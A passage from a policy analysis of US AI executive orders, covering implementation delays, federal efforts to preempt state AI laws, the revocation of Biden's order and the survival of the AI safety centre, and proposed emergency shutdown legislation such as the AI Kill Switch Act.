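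Their method can't distinguish tasks that nobody did from tasks that officials completed quietly, so 40% is a minimum. Order 14409 shows how large the undercount could be, since the government may have completed several of its tasks without reporting them. But an unpublished list of AI uses doesn't meet the requirement, even if officials compiled it, because the list was meant to inform the public. Stanford researchers later built a tracker for Order 14110 that divided it into 150 requirements.

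GAO, the congressional auditor, can ask agencies for internal records, which gives it an advantage over outside researchers. In a December 2023 audit, it found that 20 of 23 large agencies had reported about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but only five of the 20 gave complete information for each use. The White House budget office was also more than two years late with final guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI. Congress had set that deadline by statute, so agencies miss deadlines set by Congress as well as those set by presidents.

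A GAO audit from September 2024 was much more favourable. It found that agencies had fully carried out all 13 of the management and hiring requirements it examined in Order 14110, such as setting up a task force on AI talent. These were mostly internal tasks with early deadlines, and the White House was paying close attention. None required a new regulation on private companies. Together, the two audits suggest that an agency's record depends heavily on what a president asks it to do.

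### What predicts delay

A shortage of staff is the most obvious cause. The Trump administration pushed out more than 19,500 technology, data and cybersecurity workers before it created Tech Force, which initially aimed to recruit 1,000 people, according to Nextgov's *OPM seeks cybersecurity talent to join Tech Force* (2026). Tech Force had brought on just 10 people by late May 2026, days before Trump told the government to expand it (Defense One, 2026). The agencies that have to test frontier models and run a clearinghouse need people with the same skills.

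Orders can also lack funding, because a president can assign work but only Congress can appropriate money for it. An agency can announce an unfunded programme on time and then run a very small one. Order 14409 relies on existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 fiscal year, and that it was unclear who would pay for new security services to states and local authorities.

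Undefined terms cause a different kind of delay. Trump left "covered frontier model" for officials to define, which made the order quicker to write but left the hardest technical decision for the next stage. Biden avoided some of this delay in 2023 by putting provisional thresholds in his order, which is probably one reason the bureau could send its survey within 88 days. However, this left the order with a crude threshold that soon became outdated.

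The need for rulemaking is the strongest predictor of delay in these cases, but there are too few cases to separate its effect from those of the other predictors. Both rules that stalled were technically complicated and affected powerful companies, and these factors could have slowed them under any procedure. Officials can also choose to go slowly. The Commerce Department took just over three years to turn the 2021 cloud order into a proposal, and during that time the president changed and the work moved between offices.

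A president who wants to shorten the lag has better options than a tighter deadline. Officials can draft the rule before the signature and publish the proposal the same day, which would have cut up to 315 days from the lag under Order 14110. They can also issue an interim final rule where the law allows one, or impose a provisional duty while they write the permanent one, as the bureau did with its survey. Publishing a proposal early keeps the public comment period, while an interim rule postpones it and a survey sent to a handful of companies avoids it.

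## Using executive orders to deregulate and to displace state AI laws

Presidents can also use executive orders to remove rules, often faster than they can make them. A decision to stop enforcing a rule can take effect the same day, as it did for the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025.

A president can use an executive order to limit enforcement of federal rules because the president supervises the officials who enforce them, and courts rarely review a decision not to bring a case. But state attorneys general and state courts enforce state laws, and they don't answer to the president.

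### What it takes to override a state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by banning them in a statute. Courts can also find that a federal statute preempts a state law by implication, for instance because a company can't obey both or because the state law obstructs the federal one. A valid agency rule can also preempt state law, but the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency can do this only within the authority Congress has given it.

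An executive order cannot displace state law unless a statute or the president's own constitutional powers support it. A president's preference for light regulation is not itself law, so conflicting with it does not invalidate a state law. Congress can turn that preference into law, as it did in 1978, when it deregulated airlines and barred states from regulating their prices, routes and services.

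### The failed moratorium of 2025

Republicans in Congress tried to do something similar for AI. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. Senate Republicans rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That autumn, supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out in early December.

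Republicans controlled both houses throughout. Several Republican senators and governors opposed the ban, partly because they wanted to keep state laws protecting children.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, days after the second attempt failed. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard". Until it does, the administration is to "check the most onerous and excessive laws" from the states. Trump told federal officials to sue states, put pressure on their funding and look for existing federal powers that might preempt their laws, but he didn't declare any state law void.

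| Mechanism | Legal theory | Deadline | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | State laws burden interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful | January 10, 2026 | Created on time; the department has backed lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota laws |
| Commerce Department list of onerous laws | None of its own, but other mechanisms depend on it | March 11, 2026 | Missed the deadline; still unpublished in late April |
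| Conditions on broadband money | The federal government can attach conditions to grants | March 11, 2026 | Unclear |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding | A federal disclosure rule would override conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list | No deadline until the list appears |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | Some state laws force companies to deceive consumers, which federal law forbids | March 11, 2026 | Proposed on July 1; no final version reported |

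### The litigation task force

The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026 solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy. The order suggests two main legal arguments, and both have problems.

One argument against state AI laws is that they unconstitutionally regulate commerce beyond the state's borders. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers must house the pigs whose pork is sold there, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A large effect on outside businesses was not enough to invalidate the law. An AI law that treats local and out-of-state developers alike would probably survive a similar challenge.

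The other argument is that existing federal regulations preempt the state laws. The federal government has few AI regulations, partly because Trump revoked or abandoned some of Biden's.

The department used neither argument in its first case. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", and the department asked to join the suit on April 24. According to the Justice Department (2026), the law imposed disclosure, reporting and prevention duties on companies that make or use AI for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent even unintentional differences in outcomes between groups such as races and sexes, and because it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

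The argument about the exemption is easier to make because the Supreme Court has become hostile to racial preferences. The argument about unintentional differences would affect far more than AI, since federal employment law has for decades restricted practices that cause them.

PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) reports that xAI's lawsuit was the first against a state AI law that the federal government had directly joined. The government may not have needed Trump's order to do so, because a 1964 civil rights statute already lets the Attorney General intervene in important equal-protection cases. The law firm Jenner & Block notes in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) that the Justice Department did not mention the task force in its press release or effects on other states in its complaint.

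Colorado's legislature then rewrote the law before it took effect. According to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), the new version drops mandatory bias audits and takes effect in January 2027, and a federal court had paused enforcement of the original. Once the old law was replaced, the court had little reason to decide the constitutional question.

Federal pressure probably contributed to the rewrite, but it wasn't the only cause. Governor Jared Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it in 2025.

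In August 2026, the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its views without joining the case. Order 14365 has an exception for child safety laws, but it applies only to the legislation that Trump's advisers were to recommend to Congress, not to the department's lawsuits.

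Neither case concerned the laws that directly target frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, which require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The list and the broadband money

The Commerce Department had to identify state laws that conflict with Trump's policy, including any that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or that violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to disclose information. The department missed its March 11 deadline, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), and it is unclear whether it has published a list since.

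The list has no legal force, but the rest of the order is much weaker without it because the department can't withhold broadband money from states until it has listed them. Listed states were to lose access to "non-deployment" funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet access. Non-deployment funds are the money left over after a state has paid for its networks.

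Congress can attach conditions to federal grants, but under Supreme Court precedent they must be clear, related to the programme's purpose, and not coercive. Trump seems to have expected a dispute over the second requirement, because he told the department to explain how a patchwork of state AI laws threatens broadband projects. The connection is weak, since a state can lay fibre-optic cable while regulating hiring software.

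A state could also object that only Congress can set such a condition. The broadband statute doesn't mention AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium tied to broadband money. Trump limited the penalty to "the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and federal law might not allow any penalty.

He also asked all agencies to consider similar conditions on their other discretionary grants. A state whose legislature had already passed a conflicting law could still get federal money if state officials signed a binding agreement not to enforce it for the duration of the grant.

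### The communications and trade regulators

Once the list appears, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has 90 days to start considering a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC regulates communication by wire and radio, and no statute clearly gives it authority over AI models, which is a serious weakness after *Loper Bright*. Even if the standard survived in court, companies would still have to follow a new federal rule in place of the state ones.

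The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, got further. It voted 2–0 to release a nine-page proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The final statement had been due 90 days after the order, but the proposal came out after 202 days.

The FTC's argument, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes it, runs as follows:

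1. AI companies have led consumers to expect outputs that accurately serve the user's own aims.
2. A company that secretly steers its model towards other aims, such as ideological ones, deceives those consumers.
3. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices.
4. A state law that requires such steering therefore conflicts with federal law, which preempts it.

The FTC's main example is Colorado's revised law. The agency thinks a developer that might be liable for discrimination by its customers will quietly adjust its model to avoid the risk.

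The argument is weak because it depends on the developer adjusting the model "secretly". The FTC accepts that a company can avoid deception by disclosing its model's aims. A developer can therefore comply with both Colorado law and federal law by telling users about the adjustment, so the two laws don't conflict. The FTC responds that a disclosure buried in the terms of service may not be enough. It could also argue that state laws obstruct federal policy by encouraging changes that are hard to explain fully.

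The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws and never showed how obeying a state law deceives consumers (EPIC, 2026). The FTC concedes that the Act does not expressly preempt state law. Courts don't have to follow the document because it is guidance, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. The think tank TechFreedom had urged the FTC to take public comments, partly because courts give more weight to guidance that an agency has considered carefully (*FTC's AI Policy Statement No Substitute for Rulemaking*), and the FTC did so for a month.

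The statement could also subject companies to more regulation. Arnold & Porter warns that any perceived bias in an AI system could prompt an FTC inquiry, including into firms that only adapt another company's model. The Cato Institute agrees with the FTC that some state laws threaten free speech, but its *Public Comment re Federal Trade Commission Request* urges the agency to use its own powers with restraint. If the FTC can punish "ideological" outputs under one president, it can also do so under the next, who may define ideology differently.

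### What the states did next

The order has not stopped states from regulating AI. Six months after Trump signed it, states were "increasingly doing just that" (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). But legislators had moved from broad laws on bias to narrower ones on subjects like chatbots for children, AI in the workplace and catastrophic risks. Levy attributes the change to governors who had vetoed or derailed broader bills as too hard on the industry, so Trump's order may have had little to do with it. On December 1, 2026, the technology trade association CCIA still described bipartisan interest and expanding regulation in the states (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

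States can also act against AI companies without an AI law. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, under general laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices. They accused the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. Such lawsuits might continue even if a campaign against state AI laws succeeded.

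### Preemption bills in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. For three years, it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. The 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

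This is a much better deal for supporters of regulation than the 2025 moratorium, which would have lasted ten years without replacing state duties with federal ones. It is also narrower, since it would cover laws about how developers train and test models but probably not laws about how employers use them. Lawyers would still argue about laws that do both, and that uncertainty helps explain why consumer groups opposed the draft.

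Labour unions and House Democrats objected too, some within hours. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, the Congressional Research Service still described it as a discussion draft. By late September, the only AI measure Congress seemed likely to pass before the midterm elections concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

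The administration has also been inconsistent about whether it wants a statute. Trump's order calls for a national standard, but Attorney General Todd Blanche rejected new AI laws in September 2026 and said existing ones were enough (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. Smith thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard but does not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

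### The case for and against the order

Trump's main argument is that fifty different sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for start-ups that can't afford many lawyers. AI companies sell the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up setting policy for the whole country, including for people who can't vote there. California had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

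That is a good argument for a national law, but a weaker one for an order that leaves every state law in force and adds doubt about which will survive. Frontier developers also face a smaller problem than fifty different sets of rules, because only three states have frontier laws, and those laws cover similar subjects.

The order's supporters also argue on national security grounds that the United States is in a race with its adversaries and that complying with state laws slows American companies down. But the order doesn't identify a state law that has delayed a model or helped a rival. A requirement to report serious incidents could also help the government spot a security problem sooner.

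Opponents argue that states have traditional authority over consumer protection and public safety, and that they can try out different rules before Congress settles on one. They also point out that Congress considered blocking state AI laws in 2025 and declined. If the administration succeeded, they argue, it would remove state protections without replacing them with federal ones, while its own framework for reviewing frontier models is voluntary.

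### Whether the argument from speed supports deregulation

In principle, speed is a reason to use executive orders to remove AI rules as well as to make them. AI changes quickly, so a rule can soon become outdated, and an outdated rule does harm while it stays in force. Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was missing many frontier models within about three years. A president who can correct such a rule at once has an advantage over Congress.

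The earlier formula can be turned round to test this. As before, p is the chance that the danger is real, h is the daily harm it does, and c is the daily cost of a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. Removing a rule now is better than waiting for Congress if

(1 − p) × c × (days saved) > p × h × (days to restore the rule)

With the same invented figures (p = 0.05, h = 10, c = 5 and 300 days saved), the left side is 1,425. The right side grows by only 0.5 for each day needed to restore the rule, so removing the rule is worthwhile unless restoring it would take more than 2,850 days, or almost eight years. These figures make a very strong case for deregulating by order.

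But the result depends heavily on h. If the danger would do 1,000 units of harm a day, the right side grows by 50 a day, and removal is worthwhile only if the government can restore the rule within about 28 days, which is unlikely for a rule that needs notice and comment. Restoring a rule also can't undo some harms, such as those from an attack with a biological weapon. A company can usually recover from a few months of unnecessary paperwork, although a small one that runs out of money may not.

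Removing a reporting rule also leaves officials with less information about whether the danger is real. They might not learn that they had made a mistake until after an accident.

For state laws, the argument from speed mostly fails because the order saves hardly any time. A state law stays in force until a court, Congress, a valid federal rule or the state itself removes it, so a developer that ignored one because of Order 14365 would have no defence in court. Companies that think a state law is unconstitutional can already ask a court to block it before it takes effect, as xAI did 82 days before Colorado's law was due to start.

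## Revocation: flexibility or instability

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. He needed only a signature, which would not be enough to cancel a state's AI law. Revocability is how easily a later decision-maker can undo an instrument, and by what procedure. Executive orders are among the most revocable government instruments. That is an advantage if early AI rules are likely to be wrong, but it is a problem if companies ignore a rule because they expect it to disappear after the next election.

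### Four ways an instrument can end

| Ending | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation by a new order | The president signs, and nobody else has to agree | Order 14110, January 2025 |
| Rescission of a rule | Usually notice and comment, though export rules are exempt | AI Diffusion Rule, November 2026 |
| Non-enforcement | Officials announce it, or just stop bringing cases | AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 |
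| Lapse | An end date passes and nobody renews the power | Defense Production Act, autumn 2025 |

Declining to enforce a rule is a quick but incomplete way to revoke it. The rule is still law, so officials can start enforcing it again without any procedure, and a company that stops complying is relying on their word.

A power can lapse even if nobody wants it to. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed in 2025, and Congress then renewed it only until September 30, 2026. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) pointed out that the Act might expire just as the government was setting up new AI security programmes, which would leave companies unsure what legal protection they had when sharing information. Congress has since extended it, but only to December 11.

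### The revocation of Order 14110

Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025. Biden's order was the 59th item on a list of 78 presidential orders and memoranda. The opening section of the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) justifies the whole list by criticising diversity programmes, border policy, "climate extremism" and excessive regulation, and doesn't mention AI. Trump told his advisers to review what agencies had done under the 78 actions only after he had revoked them.

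Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump gave a reason specific to AI in Order 14179, where he called the existing policies "barriers to American AI innovation". According to the text in the U.S. Code, if an agency couldn't immediately cancel something it had done under Biden's order, it had to grant every available exemption until it could. Trump was using a form of non-enforcement until the agencies could complete the rescission.

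Developers' duty to report to the government ended at once. It had been in effect until that Monday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), although the Commerce Department had used it for only one survey. A general freeze on regulations also stopped the department's unfinished rules for AI developers and cloud companies, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*.

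Trump gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI. The office replaced them in April 2025, but the new versions kept several of Biden's requirements, including a chief AI officer in each agency and public lists of AI uses.

### What survived

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thought guidelines, programmes and regulations were more at risk than finished projects, which it expected to survive. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already published a guide to managing the risks of generative AI, so companies could keep using it whatever happened to the order.

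Some programmes also survived. Biden's order had started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power, data and models, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for making the pilot a lasting operation. The national emergency over foreign hacking, on which Biden's cloud duties relied, continued as well, as Trump told Congress in a letter printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). That emergency dated from Barack Obama's presidency, so revoking Biden's order did not end it.

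The safety commitments that 16 companies made to Biden were never legally binding, so Trump had nothing to revoke and the companies remained free to keep or drop them.

### The AI Safety Institute under new names

The Commerce Department created the U.S. AI Safety Institute within NIST under powers older than Order 14110. Biden's administration announced the institute the day after he signed the order, and many people assumed that it depended on the order. The revocation removed one of the reasons for having the institute but not its legal basis. The institute also had industry support, with Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon among more than 45 organisations that had asked Congress to give it a basis in statute.

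In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though it stayed inside NIST. He wanted it to focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

The institute's testing agreements also survived, and government testing expanded after Trump revoked the order that people associated with it. The institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 a spokesperson said they were "ongoing" under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month. By then it had completed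 more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

But the centre's independence is now in doubt. In November 2026, sources told the Associated Press that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. It also has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, presumably because of Trump's September order on terminology. None of these changes required the president to revoke anything, so an office can outlast the president who set it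 up and still lose much of its value to the public.

### The data-centre order

On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141 to speed up the construction of AI data centres on federal land. The law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* that Trump did not include it among the orders he revoked on his first day. He revoked it on July 23, 2025, in Executive Order 14318, 190 days after Biden signed it.

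The replacement has much the same aim and also offers federal land. It differs mainly in its conditions. Biden wanted developers to match their electricity use with new clean power, whereas Trump's order supports equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power. It also provides for financial support and faster environmental reviews. A project can qualify if, for example, its sponsor commits at least $500 million or it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand.

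Trump revoked both of Biden's AI orders but reversed the policy in only one of them. So a company planning a data centre on federal land had to rework its plans but not abandon them.

### How long executive orders last

The leading study is Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017), which examined all the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. Thrower used survival analysis, which estimates how the risk of an event changes over time, and found that an order's lifespan depends on both its fixed features and the changing political climate. Orders are more likely to be revoked when a president of the other party inherits them. The risk is also higher if the president who signed them had a friendly Congress, perhaps because that president had less reason to compromise.

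*Executive Action that Lasts* extends her data to nearly 6,500 orders issued up to January 2021. About 74% of them were never revoked. For orders that weren't ceremonial, the chance of revocation in the next full presidential term was about 11%. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the successor came from the other party, and about 3 points higher when the order was signed under a friendly Congress.

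The content of an order also affects how likely it is to be revoked. Presidents revoked 21% of the orders that directly moved, released or set aside government property or staff, compared with 30% of the others. If one president sells a piece of land, the next gains little by revoking the order to sell it.

These averages should be read with some care. In 1986, Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 old orders at once, most of which had long since served their purpose. Those revocations make up about 23% of the total in Thrower's original data, and her main results are weaker without them.

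Presidents also change orders without revoking them. According to the study *Between Two Fires*, presidents later altered half of all orders issued between 1949 and 2013 and revoked 31%. They were less likely to do so when they faced an opposing Congress or high public disapproval.

Revocation seems to have become more common since then. Trump revoked 11 of Obama's executive orders on taking office in 2017, but he revoked 67 of Biden's on his first day in 2025, along with 11 memoranda. He has already doubled Biden's record for revocations, according to Good Morning America. A company that relied on the historical average would now probably overestimate how long a contested order will last.

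The research gives mixed predictions for Executive Order 14110, which lasted 448 days. Biden signed it when Republicans controlled the House, which should have helped it last. But his successor came from the other party, and most of the order was instructions for future work, which are easy to cancel.

### Two arguments about easy reversal

The case for revocable instruments has three premises:

1. Governments will often get early AI rules wrong.
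2. Evidence of their mistakes will arrive quickly.
3. Officials who can easily reverse a rule will do so when the evidence changes.

If all three are true, revocable instruments should produce better policy than statutes, which Congress may leave in place long after they stop working.

The case against them also has three:

1. Presidents reverse rules mainly because power has changed hands.
2. Companies know this.
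3. A company that expects a rule to disappear will put off complying with it, or delay investments that depend on it.

On this view, a revocable rule changes behaviour less than its text suggests, and the government may never learn whether the rule would have worked.

Someone could accept that early rules are often wrong and still oppose revocable ones, because the main disagreement is over what prompts a reversal. The revocation of Order 14110 supports the critics. Trump cancelled it on inauguration day, in a list that included no reason related to AI, and had its results reviewed afterwards. A defender can reply that voters had just elected a president who promised to repeal it, and that elections are supposed to change policy. That is a good argument that the revocation was democratic, but not that it was based on evidence.

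### Whether companies wait

Economists have good evidence that political uncertainty delays investment. In *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles* (2012), Brandon Julio and Youngsuk Yook studied companies in 48 countries between 1980 and 2005. They found that, after allowing for growth prospects and economic conditions, investment was on average 4.8% lower in national election years than in other years. In *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (2016), Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion found that American companies invested less when policy uncertainty rose, especially when their investments were hard to reverse.

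These studies measure capital spending in general, not compliance with AI rules. AI companies have kept building data centres rapidly despite frequent policy changes, but the argument about waiting is probably stronger for compliance, which brings in no revenue.

Suppose that complying early costs K, and that complying in a rush after waiting costs R, which is higher. Let s be the chance that the rule survives. If the company waits, it pays R only if the rule survives, so complying early is cheaper when

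K < s × R

With hypothetical costs of $2 million for K and $3 million for R, the company should comply early only if the rule has more than a two-thirds chance of surviving. An average executive order, with an 11% risk of revocation in the next term, would be well above that threshold. A divisive order issued shortly before a close election might fall below it.

The government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule two days before the first compliance deadline. Exporters that had waited to prepare avoided the expense, while those that had prepared early had spent money for nothing and may be slower to prepare next time.

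### From deregulation to model review

Trump's own change of course is better evidence for the defenders of revocability. He came into office opposed to most AI regulation, but in June 2026 he signed Order 14409 on the voluntary review of frontier models. Arnold & Porter called it "a notable departure" for his administration. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that an earlier version was partly a response to Anthropic's Mythos model. New evidence about what models could do had changed the policy without a presidential election in between.

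But the evidence concerned automated hacking, a danger that Biden's 2023 order had already named. Trump ended the reporting duty before models capable of such hacking became a pressing problem, and he signed an order on reviewing them 498 days after ending the duty. The new review is voluntary, so it doesn't fully replace what he revoked, although the old duty's computing threshold also had gaps.

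Flexible policy works better when the staff and expertise behind it are stable. The government could respond in 2026 less because executive orders are easy to revoke than because it already had a centre with trained staff, working agreements with developers and experience from dozens of evaluations. The centre outlasted Biden's order because it had never depended on it. If Trump had closed the centre in January 2025, he could still have signed the same order in June 2026, but officials would have been far less able to carry it out.

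Officials respond to industry pressure as well as to evidence about risk. Industry objections delayed Order 14409, and the final version gave the government less time with each model. Well-connected companies can easily get such an instrument changed because a president can revise it with little difficulty.

### India's advisory of March 2024

India reversed itself much faster. On March 1, 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. Platforms also had to label such models as fallible and report within 15 days on what they had done.

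Start-ups and investors objected strongly. Within days, the junior technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the permission requirement was meant for large platforms, not start-ups, though the advisory had not made that distinction. On March 15, the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission and reporting requirements but kept the labeling requirement.

This is close to what defenders of revocable instruments hope for. The ministry made a mistake, heard about it and corrected most of it in 14 days, without a change of government. A statute with the same flaw could have lasted for years.

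But the officials had learned how costly and unclear their requirement was, not anything new about the dangers of untested models. The advisory's legal force was also doubtful, so a company that wanted to obey the law couldn't be sure whether it needed permission. Publishing a draft for two weeks of public comment would probably have produced the same objections, without leaving companies to wonder in the meantime whether their chatbots were legal.

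## Emergency powers written in advance

India's technology ministry improvised its permission rule, and the US Commerce Department improvised in June 2026 when it used an export-control letter to take two Anthropic models offline. A legislature can prepare for such moments with standby emergency legislation, a statute whose powers lie dormant until a defined trigger occurs. Its drafters have seven things to settle:

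- the trigger, meaning what has to happen, or be about to happen, before anyone can use the powers;
- who declares that it has happened;
- what that person may order;
- how long an order lasts;
- who can review it, and how soon;
- whether the government pays people who lose money because of it;
- the penalty for disobeying.

Legislators often leave some of these open. The National Emergencies Act, for instance, doesn't define an emergency or cap the number of renewals.

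### Ackerman's rising majorities

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a strict time limit in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article about how to respond to terrorist attacks. Under his design, a president could act alone for a week or two. The emergency would then end unless a majority of the legislature voted to continue it for about two months. Each further two-month extension would need a larger majority, first 60%, then 70%, then 80%. Ackerman also wanted the state to compensate innocent people it had detained.

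Ackerman's design reverses the current American arrangement. Today 34 senators can keep an emergency in force by upholding a president's veto, but at the last stage of his design 21 could end one. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a simple majority and later ones need 60%.

A minority could end the powers while the danger continues, but legislators would have had more than six months to pass an ordinary law by the time the 80% rule applied.

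A harder objection is that emergency powers tend to become normal. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. The emergency ended in November 2017, but only after parliament had written versions of several of the powers into ordinary law. Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority for each extension would have made the extensions harder, but it wouldn't have stopped a simple majority from making the powers permanent.

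### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. The disclosure explains the bill's timing better than its content, since the sponsor's copy has a drafting date of July 13, eight days before the disclosure.

The bill would apply to a company that operates a covered AI system and offers it to others through a hosted service or a similar channel. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices.

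Both numbers could leave important models uncovered. Read literally, the revenue test exempts any model in its first year, since a model launched in June 2026 would have no 2025 revenue. A court might treat successive models as one technology, but the text doesn't settle this.

The cost test has a similar weakness to Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so some might fall below the cost threshold, depending on whether "developed" includes experiments as well as the final training run. If rental prices halve, $100 million buys twice as much computing, so the threshold measured in operations rises while developers need less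 and less computing to reach a given ability.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, taking models' capabilities into account. These updates could close the gaps, but 90 days is very short, given that the Commerce Department took 315 days just to publish a proposal under Biden's order.

Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to require companies to maintain the ability to stop their models. The power to issue emergency orders doesn't appear to depend on these rules, so the Secretary could probably use it as soon as the bill became law.

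An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It could suspend particular accounts, end all user access or shut the system down. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their consent.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and could go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Asking the Secretary wouldn't pause the order. The bill has no deadline for the court, no end date for an order and no compensation clause. This route to court would be open only to the company that received the order, not to a customer like Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June letter.

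Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and breaking the other duties a fine of up to $2 million a day, in both cases after a hearing. The larger fine comes to at most $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than that from its model could keep running it and still take in more than it paid in fines, at least until the Attorney General persuaded a court to intervene.

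The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If it doesn't pass, he can reintroduce it as part of the new Democratic majority's leadership.

### The loss-of-control trigger

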